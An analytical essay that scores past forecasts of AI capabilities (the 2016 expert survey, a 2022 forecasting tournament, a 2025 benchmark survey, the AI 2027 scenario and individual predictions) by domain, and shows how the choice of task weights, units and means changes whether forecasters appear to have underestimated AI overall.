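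The ranking was right at the extremes. The experts ranked poker first, and AI was beating professionals by 2019. They ranked publishable theorems, the Putnam mathematics contest, a bestselling novel and the deciphering of an unknown language last, and AI had done none of these by 2023. They hardly distinguished between the tasks in the middle. For 15 of the 32 tasks, including all six that produced most of the penalty, the median date for a 50% chance was exactly ten years away. The experts gave identical forecasts (10% in five years, 50% in ten and 90% in fifteen) for assembling any LEGO set and for answering open-ended factual questions better than an expert. AI was answering such questions in 2022, but no robot could do the LEGO task by 2023.

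Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, suggests that people may pick a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, and give much the same number whenever they are asked. Respondents in 2016 put easy-sounding tasks about three years away, medium ones five to ten, and hard ones about fifty. When AI Impacts repeated the questions in 2022, the expected date for the median task had moved back by three years, about half the time that had passed. If Alexander is right, the experts' good overall score in 2016 was partly luck, because ten years happened to be a reasonable average for tasks that would arrive at very different times.

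### The same tasks in late 2026

By late 2026 the survey was more than ten years old, and several of its forecasts looked quite different. The table below gives the paper's median forecast for 13 of the tasks, converted to a calendar year. These medians combine both groups of respondents, so they differ a little from those Levermore used. The third column gives the median chance of success by mid-2026, according to the respondents who gave probabilities.

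| Task | Median forecast | Chance by mid-2026 | Outcome | Forecast error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals, including thinking them up | 2059 | 5% | Partly met in 2026 | Upward, about +33 years if it counts |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam contest | 2050 | 5% | Almost certainly feasible by 2026 | Upward, at least +24 years |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 50% | Done in 2022 | Upward, +4 years |
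| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | 50% | Done in 2021 | Upward, +3 years |
| Write a school history essay that gets high grades | 2026 | 25% | Done in 2023 | Upward, +3 years |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a typical person | 2024 | 65% | Done in 2022 | Upward, +2 years |
| Beat the fastest people over 5 km on a two-legged robot | 2028 | 30% | Almost certainly feasible by 2026 | Upward, +2 years |
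| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 70% | Done in 2019 | Roughly on time |
| Beat the best people at Angry Birds | 2019 | 90% | Not done by 2023 | Downward, at least 4 years late |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players | 2022 | 70% | Not done by 2023 | Downward, at least 1 year late |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | 55% | Not done by 2023 | Downward, at least 1 year late |
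| Assemble any LEGO set | 2024 | 57.5% | Not done by 2023 | Probably downward |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2027 | 27.5% | Not done by 2023 | Not yet due |

The outcomes up to 2023 come from Alexander. Angry Birds, StarCraft and laundry were downward surprises, because their forecast dates had passed and nobody had shown a success. A robot that folded laundry at a shop worker's speed in 2026 would still be four years late. The forecast date for LEGO was still a year away in 2023, but a downward surprise seems likely because robots were still doing badly at household tasks at the start of 2026.

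The biggest errors are in mathematics. The experts thought AI was about 34 years away from matching the best undergraduates on the Putnam, an American mathematics contest. The nearest comparison is the International Mathematical Olympiad. NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* reports that in July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, said their models had achieved full marks, which only seven of 666 human contestants managed. The Putnam covers more advanced material than the olympiad, but by September AI systems had also solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4's research-level problems, so the best labs' models could very likely match the best undergraduates.

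The theorem task is harder to judge because a system has to routinely come up with theorems and prove them without human help, and the results have to be good enough for top journals. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, reports that in June the best model solved six or seven of the ten research-level problems in a test called First Proof, but people had chosen those problems. In October OpenAI released 722 research papers with AI-created solutions to problems from across mathematics, according to The Information's *How OpenAI Beat Math*, but releasing the papers doesn't show that top journals would accept them.

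Headlines collected in early December by AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* go further, reporting that an Anthropic mathematician and Claude posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Relying on that claim would be rash until mathematicians have had time to examine it. Even a correct proof wouldn't meet the survey's requirement that AI generate the theorem, because people posed the question long ago. Still, this forecast would become a downward surprise only if AI failed to meet that requirement until 2059.

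### The robots that ran early

Running has turned out very differently from laundry. In April 2025, robots took part in a half-marathon in Beijing. China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026) reports that most could hardly move without remote control. Only six teams finished, all in more than two and a half hours. On 19 April 2026, a two-legged robot made by the phone company Honor ran the same event autonomously in 50:26, beating the human world record of 57:20. Bell's *A humanoid robot sprints to victory in Beijing* (2026) reports that another Honor robot finished in 48:19, but with a person steering it remotely.

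The survey asked about 5 km through city streets. At its average pace over 21 km, the winning robot would cover 5 km in just under 12 minutes, while the fastest people take about twelve and a half. Robots have also outrun people over 100 metres. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026) reports a time of 9.39 seconds in August, against Usain Bolt's 9.58, and ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026) reports one of 8.86 a few days later. Robots that are faster than people at 100 metres and at 21 km can presumably win at 5 km.

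Jacobs (2026), in *Humanoid robots race past humans to set Beijing half-marathon record*, reports that the winning robot crashed into a railing just before the finish and needed help to get up. The human runners used a parallel track to avoid collisions, and running among them might be considerably harder for a robot. The winner's body also contributed a lot to the result, with legs 95 cm long and built-in liquid cooling. Still, the survey question required only that a two-legged robot beat the fastest people, not that it understand its surroundings as well as they do.

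The pattern Levermore found in 2023 has partly held. Language and coding still came early, and the two missed game tasks in the table still came late. But the robotics results are now mixed, since running came about two years early and laundry came late. Steering a strong, fast body along a road has proved much easier than handling soft, unfamiliar objects.

The 2023 scoring could not have shown how badly the experts had misjudged mathematics, because they gave both mathematics tasks a low chance of being done by then and neither had been, so each added a nearly perfect 0.01 to the sum. AI can do a task earlier than forecast at any time before the forecast date, but it can only be late once that date has passed. Until 2050, a forecast for that year will therefore look accurate unless AI does the task early. This tilts the updated table towards upward surprises, in addition to the effect of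 which tasks are on the list.

### Feasible, attempted and done

The upward surprises are also more certain than the downward ones because of the survey's definition of "feasible". A task that AI has done must have been feasible, but one that it hasn't done may also have been feasible for years. Levermore says that his count of successes is probably too low for this reason, and that labs may also have kept some successes private.

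Angry Birds is the most likely example. Players use a catapult to knock down towers of blocks, and the score gives immediate feedback, which should suit reinforcement learning. The experts thought it would be easy and were 90% sure that AI would beat the best players by about 2022. It is the only task on which Alexander found them wrong at that level of confidence. But it is an old phone game with an annual contest for researchers, and a company gains very little by beating it. Perhaps the best-resourced labs could have done it in a year and never bothered. If so, the forecast was right about ability, and there was no downward surprise.

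Folding laundry is a better candidate for a real downward surprise. A robot that folds clothes as quickly as a shop worker would be worth a lot of money, and robotics researchers have worked on folding for years, so lack of interest is a poor explanation for the delay. The experts seem to have underestimated how hard the task was.

Whether AI reached the StarCraft milestone earlier or later than forecast depends on the survey's exact wording. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players. If that had been the survey's test, AI would have passed it about three years early. But the survey asked for a system that beats the *best* players at least half the time, "given a video of the screen". AlphaStar hadn't shown that it could beat the very best under normal conditions, and it got its information from the game's software instead of a picture. DeepMind had also limited how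 quickly it could act, to make the contest fairer, so a faster version might have won more often. Levermore's change of verdict on StarCraft shows that a careful judge could easily decide either way.

A strict reading of a task can also cast doubt on an upward surprise. The Python task was to write readable code for an algorithm such as quicksort, a common method of sorting lists, when "given only" a definition of a sorted list and some examples of quicksort at work. Language models' training data included many quicksort programs. The models passed in 2021, three years early, if "given" refers only to what the user supplies. But if it also covers training data, they were not doing the task the researchers had in mind, which was to work out the algorithm from examples. Levermore and Alexander both count the task as done.

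Even the forecast year can be unclear, as the school essay shows. Alexander dates the first success to 2023 and is amazed that the experts had predicted exactly that year. Levermore, judging in February 2023, counted the essay as not yet done. But the 2023 prediction came only from the respondents who gave numbers of years, whose median for a 50% chance was seven years. The respondents who gave probabilities put the chance at 25% within ten years and 50% within twenty, which implies 2036. Grace and colleagues combined the two groups and got 2026. If the first success came in 2023, the forecast error is zero, +3 years or +13 years, depending on which of the survey's medians we use.

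## Forecasts made since 2022, scored by domain

Since 2022, forecasters have more often predicted scores on named benchmarks by fixed dates, and the outcomes are now known for several sets of these forecasts. These sets cover a narrower range of work than the 2016 survey and include little about robots.

### Four upward surprises in one tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were either experts in subjects such as AI and climate change or superforecasters, generalists with proven records of accurate prediction. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers by mid-2025.

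Four of those questions asked how well AI would do on particular tests. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts. The fourth question asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

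| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

All four forecasts underestimated AI progress, with scores higher than forecasters expected and the gold medal coming sooner. The errors differed a lot in size. Experts gave the QuALITY result a 43.5% chance, so it can't have surprised them much, while superforecasters gave the olympiad gold about a 2.3% chance.

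The four results are also not fully independent. Language models produced all of them, so anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 would have been wrong on every question for the same reason. All four tasks involve language or mathematics, so they provide almost no evidence about what the same people would have got wrong about robots or computer vision.

The forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies outside AI. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. Across the resolved questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering in their own fields, so an overall accuracy score would have hidden how much worse they did on AI.

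*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) concludes more broadly that AI capabilities have "consistently surprised experts for over a decade". Its best example is a forecasting contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, organised in 2021. The forecasters predicted that the best model would score 12.7% on the MATH benchmark by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model scored about 50%.

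But the next round fits the claim less well. Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023, with the advantage of having just watched the earlier forecasts fail. He slightly overestimated the MATH result (69.6%, the 41st percentile of his predicted range) and slightly underestimated the MMLU result (86.4%, the 66th percentile). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) ranks him and the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, as the best calibrated in that experiment, and superforecasters on another platform, Hypermind, as the furthest below the results.

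The "over a decade" part is doubtful too. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) mentions a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters tended to expect *faster* progress than occurred.

### What 421 people expected of 2025

A survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress to the public, covers more kinds of work. Between late November 2024 and January 2025, 421 people predicted the best scores AI would achieve on five benchmarks by the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the results with the organisers.

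| Benchmark | Kind of task | Score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points |
| Cybench | Professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 points |
| OSWorld | Simple jobs on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points |
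| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |

(RE-Bench isn't a percentage. A score of 0 matches the starting code that the model receives, and 1 matches a solution by human experts.)

Most of these people said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. If their optimism had carried over evenly to every benchmark, they should have overestimated progress on all five, but they clearly did so on only one.

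The largest error was on Cybench, and a task missing from the results explains little of it. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, notes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the winning result came from 39 of the benchmark's 40 tasks, of which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32. Even if the model had failed the missing task, it would have scored 80%, 18 points above the forecast. Epoch AI read some forecasters' reasons and found two likely mistakes. Some hadn't extrapolated the existing trend, and many thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. The second mistake is about disclosure, so part of the 20-point error may not be about capability. The starting score of 35% may also have been out of date, since *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) mentions a government evaluation that the organisers hadn't known about.

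The computer-use result is less certain. Epoch AI first gave the OSWorld outcome as 66.3% and later raised it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error. The benchmark's maintainers also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks use live web data, so the forecast and the outcome refer to somewhat different tests. Forecasters who expected slow progress thought the tasks needed good vision, which is often a weakness of language models. They may well have been right about that weakness, but they overestimated how much the test depends on vision, since a model can do much of OSWorld without looking at a screen.

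In software, the crowd expected SWE-bench scores to approach 90%, as scores on other benchmarks had once they started to climb. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the SWE-bench questions are faulty, and doubts that this explains why scores fell short of the 88% forecast. But if the true figure is 10%, a model that solved every sound question would score about 90%, so the forecast left almost no room for mistakes. If more than 12% of the questions are impossible to pass, no model could have reached 88%.

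### A good median made of two bad ones

FrontierMath looks like a triumph of forecasting, with an error of less than one point. However, OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and reported that it had scored about 24% on a benchmark where the previous best was 2%. As AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes, people who answered after the announcement were generally more bullish. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI puts the median from before the announcement at about 30% below the eventual score and the median from after it at about 10% above. The combined forecast was accurate because two groups missed in opposite directions. (The later group had also started from OpenAI's own figure for o3. Epoch AI's best measurement was 18.7%, and its measurements settled the question.)

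Other forecasters erred in different directions on the same benchmarks. On Metaculus, four people gave a combined forecast of 77.3% for SWE-bench Verified. The actual score was 80.9%, which was higher than they predicted but lower than the AI Digest crowd predicted. Four people are too few to tell us much about forecasters in general. Cotra overestimated nearly every benchmark in the survey except FrontierMath, and still finished ahead of 418 people.

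General beliefs about AI did not help forecasters much either. Epoch AI compared those who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 with those who expected it later. The second group predicted results on the five benchmarks slightly more accurately, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Participants could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Averaged over the five benchmarks, about 81% of the ranges did contain it, so most of these forecasters had a fair idea of how uncertain they were. They were most overconfident on the hacking benchmark, Cybench, where 70% of the ranges contained the result.

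Survey respondents also forecast OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models' abilities are. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would rise from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and it did. Many forecasters had argued that models would struggle to invent truly new threats. Epoch AI thinks they were right, but they overlooked that a model could also reach "high" by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training.

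That was a modest upward surprise, since events with a 30% chance happen fairly often. The outcome also depended on OpenAI's own decision, and a company may raise a rating as a precaution. The forecasters did better on hacking and on models' ability to act independently, giving 60% and 65% to rises from "low" to "medium", both of which happened. Their probabilities implied about one and a half rises across these three categories, and OpenAI made three.

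### A scenario that ran too fast

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published a far bolder set of predictions in April 2025. *AI 2027* is a detailed story in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent within about two years. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his co-authors wanted it to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. Its overall timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing, so it is fair to score the story's pace as a forecast, though they wouldn't have bet on every detail.

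In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the authors estimate that progress on their quantitative measures ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure averages several categories, including computing power and company finances, so it isn't a measure of capability. The individual predictions about what AI would be able to do are more useful:

| Prediction for 2025 | The authors' grading | Direction |
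| --- | --- | --- |
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of the year | 74.5% | Downward, −10.5 points |
| Length of coding task that models complete 80% of the time | 0.66 times the pace of the published graph, 1.04 times that of a corrected one | Downward, or on pace |
| How much AI speeds up research on AI software | Behind | Downward |
| Agents that impress in demonstrations but are unreliable in practice | Broadly accurate, though coding agents may have been slightly more reliable | About right |
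| A model that is a good hacker | Very strong when assisting people, unclear when alone | Unclear |
| A model that could substantially help someone design a biological weapon | On track | About right |

SWE-bench is the clearest miss. The forecast was for the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by the summer, but it reached only 74.5%. At the end of the year it was still about four points below the summer forecast.

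The task-length prediction has two grades because its authors drew one of their graphs wrongly. Progress matched the path their model implied but fell well behind the line they published. A tally of *stated* forecasts should use the published line, so this counts as a downward surprise, though the cause was a plotting error and not a mistaken belief about AI.

The AI Futures Project's forecast of the research speed-up assumed that AI was already helping programmers considerably in early 2025. A controlled trial by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, then found that experienced developers took *longer* when they could use AI tools. The AI Futures Project explained in reply to a reader that much of the apparent shortfall in the speed-up comes from that mistaken assumption.

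The forecasters graded their own predictions, and the vaguer ones left room for generous grading. For example, "impressive but unreliable" would fit many possible outcomes in 2025. The precise predictions scored worse, which is a reason to discount the good grades for the vague ones.

Members of the same group also entered the AI Digest survey, where expecting fast progress helped them in one domain and hurt them in others. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of its staff did particularly well on Cybench, where progress beat the crowd's forecast. Jonas Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench, and Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen did worst on RE-Bench, in each case because they had expected too much progress.

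Some individuals made bolder forecasts. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection that checks named people's forecasts, records that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. Each of these famous mathematical problems carries a million-dollar prize. None of the models solved one, so at least one forecaster had a downward surprise in mathematics, even though AI achieved olympiad golds that year. *2025 in AI predictions* also grades Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 as "Mostly false, though jagged capabilities make evaluation difficult." McLau's forecast was easier to evaluate because it named a task.

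### Early results for 2026

In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts to forecast the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the level expected for 2030 about four to five years early. The best score for 2026 can't be lower than that, so the 2026 forecast was at least 19 points too low.

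The result sounds less dramatic in whole problems, because the set had only 15, as a reader noted in a comment on the institute's post. The experts' forecast amounted to about two correct answers and GPT-5.2 got five, so the surprise, though real, rests on a difference of about three problems. Earlier models had collectively solved three, though no single model had solved more than one.

The panel's next forecast, made in April and May 2026, was of the longest software task that any model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Task length was measured by the time a human expert would need, and the starting figure was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR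 added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That beat the public's forecast with more than seven months to go. It was slightly below the other two forecasts, so progress hasn't yet exceeded what the experts expected, although it probably will.

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 reach some domains that the groups left out. In January she chose five kinds of task. For each she named one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her scoring as of 13 August:

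| Domain | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) | Her verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | Solve the olympiad's hardest problem: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: arguable | Well ahead |
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a strong player at *Slay the Spire 2*: not done | A bit ahead |
| Designing games | Make a simple visual novel: probably done | Make an excellent text adventure: not done | A bit ahead |
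| Organising events | Plan a child's birthday party: unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 guests: not done | Roughly on track |
| Making video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a film of festival quality: not done | Roughly on track |

Cotra concludes that AI is reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she predicted, but her own probabilities support a more cautious conclusion. They implied that AI would do five of the ten tasks by the end of the year, and by mid-August it had clearly done two, probably three and arguably four. With more than a third of the year left, AI could be somewhat ahead of her forecast or about in line with it. She relied heavily on two AI models to check the evidence, and she notes that she had picked tasks that are easy to specify, which tends to favour AI.

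The birthday party is the most interesting of the ten because every part of the job seems within reach of current models, yet Cotra couldn't find a documented case of one doing the whole job. Perhaps nobody wants to spend the money and effort on it, a problem that also made Angry Birds hard to judge in the 2016 survey.

Her errors also changed direction. She was too optimistic about most benchmarks for 2025, but by early March 2026 she already thought her new forecast for the length of software tasks AI could complete was too cautious. A forecaster's bias can evidently reverse within about a year, so past errors aren't a safe basis for correcting the next forecast.

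### The domains side by side

There are almost no scored forecasts of what robots can do. *Why we were wrong about humanoids* describes State of AI's failed prediction about humanoid robots, but that prediction was about how much money investors would put into them, not what the robots could do. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has also made robotics forecasts, which may eventually help fill the gap. Scored forecasts are just as scarce for visual perception, even though it accounts for most of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam.

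The table below sorts the forecasts that each belong to a single domain. "Tournament" means both the experts and the superforecasters of 2022. "Survey" means the 421 people who answered AI Digest, and "panel" means the institute's AI experts. Cotra's entries for 2026 are provisional.

| Domain | Upward surprise | Close to the forecast | Downward surprise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | Tournament (MATH, olympiad gold); Cotra (2026 tasks) | Steinhardt (MATH in 2023); survey (FrontierMath) | McLau (Millennium Prize problem) |
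| Language and general knowledge | Tournament (MMLU, QuALITY) | Steinhardt (MMLU in 2023) | |
| Software engineering | Panel (LiveCodeBench Pro) | | Survey (SWE-bench); *AI 2027* authors (SWE-bench, task length) |
| AI research | | Survey (RE-Bench) | *AI 2027* authors (research speed-up) |
| Cybersecurity | Survey (Cybench) | | |
| Computer use | Survey (OSWorld) | | |
| Biology and chemistry | Survey (OpenAI's risk level) | *AI 2027* authors (help with weapons) | |
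| Playing and designing games | Cotra | | |
| Organising events | | Cotra | |
| Making video | | Cotra | |
| Visual perception | | | |
| Robotics | | | |

Of the 11 entries from groups (the tournament, survey and panel), eight are upward surprises, two are close to the forecast, and one, SWE-bench, is a downward surprise. Four of the upward surprises come from the tournament and probably share a single cause, so the eight-to-one ratio overstates how lopsided the record is. Individuals and small teams who expected very fast progress more often had surprises in both directions, and their downward surprises are mostly in software and AI research.

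Nearly all of these forecasts were also about work that a model does in text or code and that a computer can grade, which is where AI has improved fastest. The 2016 survey is still the best scored evidence on robots, and its results were mixed, since laundry has taken robots longer than forecast and running took them less time.

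## Why the overall verdict depends on how tasks are weighted

The 421 people who answered AI Digest's survey overestimated AI on one benchmark and underestimated it, at least slightly, on the other four. To turn that record into a verdict on AI as a whole, someone has to combine the errors. The simplest way is to multiply each error by a weight for how much the task counts, then add up the results:

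V = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

Here e₁ is the forecast error on the first task and w₁ is its weight, and the weights add to 1. A positive V means the forecasters underestimated AI overall, and a negative V means they overestimated it. A weight can be zero but not negative, since a negative weight would count better results as worse ones.

The dependence on weights takes two lines to prove:

1. If no error is negative, no term in the sum is negative, so no choice of weights can make V negative. (The same holds with the signs reversed.)
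2. If one error is positive and another is negative, putting nearly all the weight on the first makes V positive, and putting nearly all of it on the second makes V negative.

The first line covers the four AI questions in the 2022 forecasting tournament, which all produced upward surprises. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) describes a similar condition, under which a combined ranking should put one option above another if every separate ranking does.

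The AI Digest survey falls under the second line. Leaving out RE-Bench, which doesn't use percentages, the errors were −7.1 points on SWE-bench Verified (software), +20 on Cybench (hacking), +12.6 on OSWorld (computer use) and +0.7 on FrontierMath. With equal weights, the average is:

V = (−7.1 + 20 + 12.6 + 0.7) / 4 = +6.55, or about +6.6 points

Now give SWE-bench a weight of w and let the other three benchmarks share the rest equally. Their errors average +11.1, so:

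V = −7.1w + 11.1(1 − w) = 11.1 − 18.2w

This is zero when w is 11.1 / 18.2, or 0.61. Once the software benchmark carries more than 61% of the weight, the verdict changes from "underestimated" to "overestimated".

A 61% weight would make software count nearly five times as much as each of the other benchmarks, which sounds extreme. The weight needed to change the verdict depends on how the other benchmarks share the rest. It is 74% if the rest all goes to Cybench, but only 9% if it all goes to FrontierMath, where the forecast was almost exactly right.

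A majority vote among the benchmarks still involves a choice of weights. Three of the four point to "underestimated", so that verdict would win, but the vote counts FrontierMath's +0.7 as much as Cybench's +20. Researchers often treat benchmarks as voters, and *Beyond Arrow* (2026) lists many attempts to combine them this way. Much of this work starts from Arrow's theorem, which shows that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can always meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Here there are only two verdicts, so a simple majority vote meets those conditions.

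### Points, problems and years

Giving tasks equal weight means little until someone has chosen the units. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) notes that averaging across tasks assumes that all the scores are the same kind of quantity. The four scores above are percentages of different totals. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems and Cybench has 40, so AI solved about 35 fewer software problems than forecasters expected and about eight more hacking problems. AI beat the forecasts by about 6.5 percentage points on average across these two benchmarks, yet it solved over 25 fewer problems in total than forecast.

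Changing the units of an error multiplies it by a positive number, so its sign stays the same but its size relative to the other errors changes. This has the same effect on V as changing the error's weight.

A common remedy is to divide each error by a standard deviation, such as that of the forecasts, so that a miss counts for more when forecasters broadly agreed. Suppose the standard deviation was 3 points for SWE-bench and 20 points for each of the others (these spreads are invented). The errors become −2.4, +1.0, +0.6 and +0.04. Their average is about −0.2, so the verdict is now "overestimated". It changes because dividing by these spreads is equivalent to giving software 69% of the weight when averaging the errors in points.

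The balance also depends on whether surprises are measured in years or in probability. Compared with the forecasts in the 2016 expert survey, AI matched the best Putnam entrants at least 24 years early and was at least four years late in beating the best Angry Birds players. In years, the mathematics surprise is several times as large. But the experts had given AI a 5% chance of succeeding at the Putnam task by mid-2026 and a 90% chance at Angry Birds. If AI still couldn't win at Angry Birds by then, the errors in probability are +95 and −90 percentage points, which nearly cancel out.

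Some outcomes can't be converted to a common unit. OpenAI's risk levels are low, medium, high and critical, with no fixed distance between them, so nobody can say how many points on Cybench equal a rise from "medium" to "high". Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, call a ranking like this an ordinal scale. An interval scale, such as Celsius, also has meaningful differences, and a ratio scale, such as mass, has a meaningful zero as well. They see two obvious ways to combine different types of scale, both with drawbacks. Keeping only the order from the richer scales throws away information, and assigning numbers to the poorer ones is arbitrary.

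### How finely to divide the tasks

A list of tasks weights each field by its number of entries, so a field with seven tasks counts seven times as much as a field with one. Of the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey that Levermore (2023) scored, seven were games: Go with limited practice, StarCraft, Angry Birds, poker, an unfamiliar computer game, and two versions of Atari. AI did one of these seven, when the experts expected 3.3, and five of the six language and coding tasks, when they expected 1.6.

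The table below averages the tasks in each group into a single entry. The games entry has an expected value of 0.47 and an outcome of 0.14.

| Division of the tasks | Entries | Expected | Done | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As the survey asked them | 32 | 9.2 | 10 | +0.8 |
| Games merged into one | 26 | 6.3 | 9.1 | +2.8 |
| Language and coding merged into one | 27 | 7.8 | 5.8 | −2.0 |
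| Both groups merged | 21 | 4.9 | 5.0 | About 0 |

Every row uses the same forecasts and results. Merging the games makes the experts' underestimate of AI larger. Merging language and coding instead turns it into an overestimate, and with both merges, the experts were almost exactly right.

Merging similar tasks can be justified, since a survey covering 50 slightly different card games would count card games too heavily. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, observe that benchmark designers usually choose weights arbitrarily, and propose that similar tasks should share weight. A natural rule would give a group of near-duplicates the same total weight as one task.

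Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that under this rule, differences too small to matter can still change a task's weight. In a list of one laundry task and three almost identical games, the laundry gets half the weight and the games share the other half. If two of the games are much more like each other than like the third, they count as a pair, so the third game gets 1/4 and each of the pair gets 1/8. If all three are equally alike, each gets 1/6. These weights stay the same however similar the games become. They therefore use a weaker rule, under which adding a near-duplicate should change the weights only of tasks close to it.

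Their method still needs a measure of how similar two tasks are, which they leave to whoever is combining the scores. Choosing one isn't easy for the 2016 list. Poker and Angry Birds are both games, but poker involves hidden cards and Angry Birds involves knocking down towers. Explaining a computer's moves in a game could be grouped with games or with language. And the case for merging the language and coding tasks is at least as strong as the case for merging the games, since large language models accomplished most of them.

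### Averages, last arrivals and first arrivals

A weighted sum lets success in one domain make up for failure in another, which some people think an overall verdict shouldn't allow. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, divides human thinking into ten broad abilities and averages an AI system's scores on them. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system roughly as versatile as a person.) OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 58% overall, despite getting zero for storing long-term memories.

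Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system with no long-term memory isn't general, whatever its average. He recalculates the score with the generalized mean:

M_p = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n]^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how much a strength can make up for a weakness. When p is 1, M_p is the ordinary average. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, equals the harmonic mean when p is −1, and approaches the lowest score as p falls without limit. GPT-5's profile scores 58% with the ordinary average, 16% with the geometric mean and 0% with the harmonic mean. Fourati prefers to average M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 24%.

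The 16% depends partly on a technical choice. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces the zero with one millionth. If he had used one ten-thousandth, the result would have been about 25%.

The choice of mean can turn an underestimate into an overestimate. A forecaster who had expected GPT-5 to score 45% on every ability would have an overall forecast of 45% under each of these rules, because any mean of identical numbers equals that number. She would have underestimated GPT-5 by 13 points using the ordinary average, but overestimated it by 29 points using the geometric mean and by 21 using Fourati's preferred measure. Fourati has a good case where abilities depend on one another, since an assistant that forgets everything may be useless for a month-long project. His case is weaker for separate tasks, since a robot's failure to fold shirts doesn't make another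 system worse at hacking.

Two other common rules ignore averages altogether. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and under that rule the last domain to arrive decides the date. Someone worried about catastrophe may care only about the first dangerous ability, and then the earliest arrival among the dangerous domains decides it. The two rules can disagree about the same record, as in this invented example:

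| Domain | Forecast | Arrival | Forecast error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking | 2030 | 2026 | +4 years |
| Mathematics | 2032 | 2026 | +6 years |
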